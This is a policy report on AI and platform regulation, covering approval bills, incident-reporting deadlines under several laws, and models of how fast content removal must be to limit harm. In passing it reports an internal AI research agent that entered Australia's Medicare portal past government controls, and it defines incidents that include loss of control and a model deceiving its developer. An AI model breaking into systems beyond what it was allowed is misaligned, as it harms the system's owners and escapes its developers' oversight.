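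Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the rules for medicines because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model under that bill, but developers might find it hard to predict which results would lead to a block.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

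OpenAI never planned to release the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so a requirement for approval before release would not have covered it. Evaluators inside the company might have examined it. Hugging Face could also have relied on the liability rule, but only for compensation after the breach.

### Objections to prior approval

Small companies would find approval hardest to afford. An outside evaluation that cost $1 million would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 20% for one with sales of $5 million. The state laws on frontier models avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties, which is reasonable as long as only rich companies can build the most dangerous models. But revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a companion chatbot. Character.AI was far too small for those laws to cover, and a small company's chatbot can harm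 a 14-year-old as much as a large company's can. A regulator could reduce the cost by publishing a standard set of tests, so that small companies would only have to pay to run them.

Large companies may also shape the rules to keep rivals out, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This suspicion has some basis, since Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Exempting small developers removes some of the advantage, though a growing company would face the full cost of compliance when it crossed the threshold. Who designs the tests matters more, because a licence protects established companies most when they have designed the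 tests themselves. The regulator therefore needs staff who can design tests without them. Leaving the companies unregulated does not reduce their influence, since they then decide alone what to test and what counts as a pass.

Rules can also go out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered models based on their size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests with roughly a sixth of the estimated computing power.

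Lawmakers can let a regulator change the numbers in a law without passing a new one, as the EU has done. They can also base a duty on a harm rather than a type of product. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not mention chatbots, but the Commission could apply it to Grok because it covers any system connected to a large platform. Ofcom could not investigate xAI because the British law has a narrower scope.

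The best-supported objection is that companies will test for show. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* concluded that the first published round of European risk assessments fell far short of its potential. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest this. Outside audits don't guarantee change either. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and that the site again refused to check all visitors' ages.

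Even a poor assessment can help a regulator. Meta had named the danger of scam advertisements in its own reports, so it cannot easily claim it had no warning. The Commission could also compare one year's report with the next. The assessments would be more useful if auditors also tested the products. When Béjar and his colleagues tested 47 of Instagram's safety features, only eight worked as Meta had described, which an auditor who read only Meta's descriptions would have missed.

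## How fast must companies report or remove a harm, and do deadlines work?

A risk assessment is due before a launch. Once a harm has occurred, other laws set deadlines for companies to report it to the authorities or remove the harmful content from the internet. Reporting deadlines are meant to shorten the notification delay, and removal deadlines are meant to shorten the remedy delay.

### The deadlines in four laws

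The table follows the texts of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*), California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), and the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| Law | What it covers | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
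| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority |
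| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or realistically faked, published without the person's consent | The platform receives a valid request | 48 hours to remove the image | The platform |

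In California and New York, a critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. Few companies have to report these incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

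Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, but the final deadline is counted from the day it learns of the incident. A long investigation into the cause therefore doesn't extend the deadline, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. The date the duty begins is less clear. *Article 73*, a page on the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before then.

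The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on Article 73, leaves out the most powerful general-purpose models because their developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days for those reports.

The Take It Down Act is the only one of the four laws under which a victim's removal request starts the deadline. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. The law applies to sites and apps that mainly offer a forum for what users post, as the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) explains.

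### Would the companies have had to report Medicare and Tumbler Ridge?

Probably not, under any of these laws, even if all of them had been in force and had applied in Australia and Canada.

The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It got past the Australian government's controls, but there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI. It therefore fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident. It also disrupted no critical infrastructure, and it was an internal research agent rather than a high-risk system on the market. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest match, but it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

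If the breach had been reportable, a deadline would have helped somewhat. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. Counting from that date, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August, but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach.

The warning might also have gone to the wrong place, because developers report to the state rather than to the victim. California's law lets officials pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's officials may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's government. The public will see only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2028.

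California's 24-hour rule did not cover the Tumbler Ridge case as it stood in June 2025, when there was a threat but no incident to report. The rule covers an imminent danger only if it comes from a critical safety incident, and a user describing gun violence to a chatbot does not meet that definition. OpenAI's staff had also decided that the danger was not imminent, so they might have reached the same decision under the law as under the company's own policy.

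The shooting in February 2026 also fell outside California's definition of a catastrophe. ChatGPT is not normally a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. If it were, OpenAI would have had up to ten days after learning of the deaths to report them, which might help investigators but would be too late to prevent those deaths.

### What Australia and Canada have proposed since

Australia's government set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It also intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. A law that copied California's definition would miss the breach that prompted it. The law would have to cover break-ins that injure nobody and models that a company never releases. It would also have to require the developer to tell the owner of the damaged system directly.

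Australian law already gives the owners of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report a cyberattack that seriously affects their services. But owners can't report an attack they haven't noticed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the intrusion weeks before the owner did, so a new deadline would be most useful if it applied to the AI developer.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants Canada to set a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. He argued in February 2026 that only "a consistent standard across the country" could hold them accountable, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

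Canada's privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it. A national duty to report would close that gap, though its effect would depend on the wording. If Parliament adopted the standard OpenAI used in 2025, a "credible and imminent" risk, the company's staff could have made the same decision. Dropping the word "imminent" would make companies report more people who never meant to hurt anyone. As a middle course, Parliament could require a report within 24 hours after trained reviewers find a threat credible, even if the threat has no date. The deadline matters less in this case than the threshold for reporting, because OpenAI's staff did not run out of time.

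### How much is a fast removal worth?

Removing a picture prevents only the views that have not happened yet. Suppose that the number of people who see a post each hour halves every *h* hours. If the platform removes it after *t* hours, the share of all views that it prevents is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

If content has a half-life of 24 hours and the platform removes it after 48 hours, the exponent is −2 and the removal prevents 25% of the views.

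| Half-life of attention | Removal after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 6 hours | 89% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 days | 99.6% | 91% | 82% |

The 48-hour rule can therefore prevent most views of a video that people find through search for weeks, but almost no views of a post in a fast-moving feed.

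In practice *t* is longer than the legal deadline, because the clock starts with the victim's request. If a woman finds and reports a faked picture of herself three days after someone posts it, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, *t* is 120 hours. With a half-life of 24 hours, the removal prevents about 3% of the views. Removing the picture as soon as she reported it would prevent only 12.5%.

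Views are also an imperfect measure of harm. A picture that hardly anyone looks at can still turn up when an employer searches for the victim's name, and she may want it gone even if nobody looks at it again. A late removal can therefore help her much more than the formula implies.

### When one post leads to others

The simple formula assumes that a post does harm only through its own views. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) uses a model in which each harmful post prompts further harmful posts, which prompt more in turn. Mathematicians call this a self-exciting process and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. The researchers describe a post by its "potential harm", the number of further posts it generates, and its half-life, the time it takes for half of those posts to appear.

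A simplified version shows why the answer changes. Let *n* be the average number of further posts that each post prompts directly, and suppose that it is below 1. One post then leads to *n* ÷ (1 − *n*) others in total. Let *s* be the share from the earlier formula, 25% in the example. If the platform removes every harmful post after the same delay, each one prompts only *n*(1 − *s*) others before it disappears. The share of further posts that the platform prevents is then

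*s* ÷ (1 − *n*(1 − *s*)).

| Further posts that each one prompts directly | Total without removal | Total if the platform removes each post after 48 hours | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.1 | 77% |

Removing a post after 48 hours prevents 25% of its views. When the material spreads easily, removing every post after the same delay prevents 77% of the further posts, because a post that never appears cannot prompt others. If the platform removes only the original, it prevents 25% however easily the material spreads. The duty to look for identical copies may therefore matter as much as the 48-hour deadline, but someone can evade it by cropping the picture.

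Rizoiu and Schneider (2023), in *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, write that removal even after 24 hours could reduce the number of harmful offspring by up to 50%. They conclude that moderation can reduce harm even on X, where posts have a short half-life. Under the simplified formula above, however, removal after 24 hours achieves almost nothing when the half-life is 30 minutes. For such a late removal to achieve more, some attention would have to last much longer than a constant half-life implies.

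Other models support much faster action. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, simulated the removal of all posts on a false story. Removal within 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, and removal after four hours cut them by 55.6%. These figures depend on a platform being able to spot and check the story in that time, which the researchers say is a generous assumption.

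### How long do platforms take?

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024, using more than 500,000 records that five platforms had submitted to a public EU database. The estimated average delay between posting and removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. TikTok's average for intimate images published without consent was also 6 days.

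The researchers then simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented at least 95% of the spread. When it took a day, it reduced the number of people who saw the material by only about 60%. When it took more than 46 days, it had almost no effect on how much illegal material was circulating.

The platforms themselves supply the data on these delays. The study leaves out removals that platforms classify as breaches of their own terms, which make up more than 99% of the total. It also excludes X because of suspicious patterns in its records. More than 90% of YouTube's records concern copyright, so its 286-day figure is weak evidence of how it handles abuse.

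Truong and colleagues also found that most platforms already respond quickly to complaints. In the platforms' 2024 reports, the median time from a notice to a decision was under 24 hours. Much of the long delay therefore comes before anyone complains, and a deadline like the one in the Take It Down Act does not shorten that period. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" and sets no fixed number of hours, although Schneider and Rizoiu's paper treats 24 hours as the EU's limit.

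### Fifty pictures on X

In a 2024 experiment for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-made nude pictures of women who did not exist. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 through its form for copyright infringement, then waited to see which ones X removed.

| How the researchers reported the picture | Pictures removed | Time |
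|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 of 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | None removed in more than three weeks |

A gap of 25 to 0 is far too large to be chance. The true removal rate for the nudity reports was probably no higher than about 11%, by the same calculation that testers use when they find no failures in a set of conversations. But the experiment covered only one platform, and the pictures came from the researchers' own accounts and showed no real people. X may treat a report from an identifiable victim differently.

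The most likely explanation is a difference in the law. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over what its users post, but no comparable federal law covered intimate images in 2024. X had the staff or software to remove a picture within about a day, and used them when ignoring a report could be expensive.

That supports the Take It Down Act, but it isn't direct evidence for a 48-hour limit. Copyright law requires only that platforms remove material "expeditiously", so the experiment suggests that legal consequences can produce fast removals without a fixed deadline. Copyright claims don't work well for many victims, though, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, who may be the person who leaked it.

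### Since the 48-hour rule took effect

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The next day, Newsroom America listed a report that the FTC, which enforces the rule, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

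These steps show that the regulator is paying attention, but not that platforms remove pictures faster. The number of complaints would not settle this, because it could rise if platforms are ignoring the law or if more victims have heard of it. Repeating the 2024 experiment on several platforms would be a better test. If X now removed within 48 hours all 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, the law would be the obvious reason.

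### Wrongful removals

A platform that leaves up an illegal intimate image after a valid request risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000. If it removes a picture in good faith because the request looked convincing, the Act protects it from lawsuits, even if the picture proves to be legal. With two days to decide, a company will be tempted to remove whatever people complain about. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, opposed the Act partly for this reason and warned that people could use it to suppress lawful speech.

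A 2020 French law, the Loi Avia, set an even shorter limit of 24 hours for platforms to remove obviously illegal posts. The Constitutional Council struck it down because deciding whether a post is illegal often takes judgement, and platforms would have had no time to wait for a court.

The Future of Free Speech project collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023 and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of those that later disappeared were legal. These figures do not show how many removals a deadline caused, though they are sometimes taken as proof of over-removal. Truong and colleagues, who use the data, point out that the count includes comments deleted by the people who wrote them. Platforms may also remove legal comments that break their rules.

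The objection is stronger for political speech than for nude pictures. Staff may need days to decide whether an insult is illegal under German law, but they can usually see at once whether a picture is intimate. The person in the picture knows best whether she consented. If a platform wrongly hides such a picture for two days, the loss is normally small. For doubtful cases, Truong and colleagues suggest making a post less visible while staff check it. Congress could also have given the person who posted the picture a formal way to object, as copyright law does.

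### Too many reports

If the law punishes late reports but not unnecessary ones, companies will report trivial events to be safe, and officials may then overlook a serious one. The EU's reporting threshold makes this more likely, because the word "serious" is hard to apply uniformly, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) argues.

Since May 2018, European privacy law has given companies 72 hours to report many leaks of personal data. That September, Britain's data protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about leaks, and that roughly a third turned out not to need reporting. The unnecessary calls were a nuisance, but a regulator can manage them with clearer examples and a short first form. The American state laws on frontier models are unlikely to cause a flood of reports, since they cover few companies and rare events. Their greater weakness is that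 a year may pass without a single incident that companies must report, even while AI agents break into other people's computers.

Notification laws can reduce harm, though perhaps not by much. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated that American state laws requiring companies to tell people about leaks of their data had cut identity theft from such leaks by about 6%. A customer who hears of a leak can at least cancel a credit card. The family of a teenager who confides in a chatbot might be able to do more with a warning, but none of the three reporting laws in the table requires the company to warn them.

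### Companies that do not look

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never checks its logs may have nothing to report and can truthfully say that it met every deadline. Checking them every day would soon turn up incidents that it has to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs, and the discovery strengthened the Australian government's case for a new law. A less careful company might decide from this example not to search its own.

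New York's wording helps a little because its 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so managers cannot delay the deadline by refusing to reach a formal conclusion. But the 72 hours still don't begin until the company has those facts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which could even make companies more inclined to avoid learning the facts.

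Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring companies to monitor their products and keep the logs, so that failing to look is a violation. They could also ask companies to record more dates. Truong and colleagues want platforms to record when a post appeared, when they first detected it or received a complaint, and when they removed it. An AI developer could record the equivalent dates for each incident. A regulator could then distinguish a company that took two months to find a breach and two days to report it from one that found a breach within an hour and took ten days to report it.

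To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators generally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. A similar rule for AI could lower the penalty for a company that finds its own near miss and reports it promptly, while leaving anyone it has hurt free to sue.
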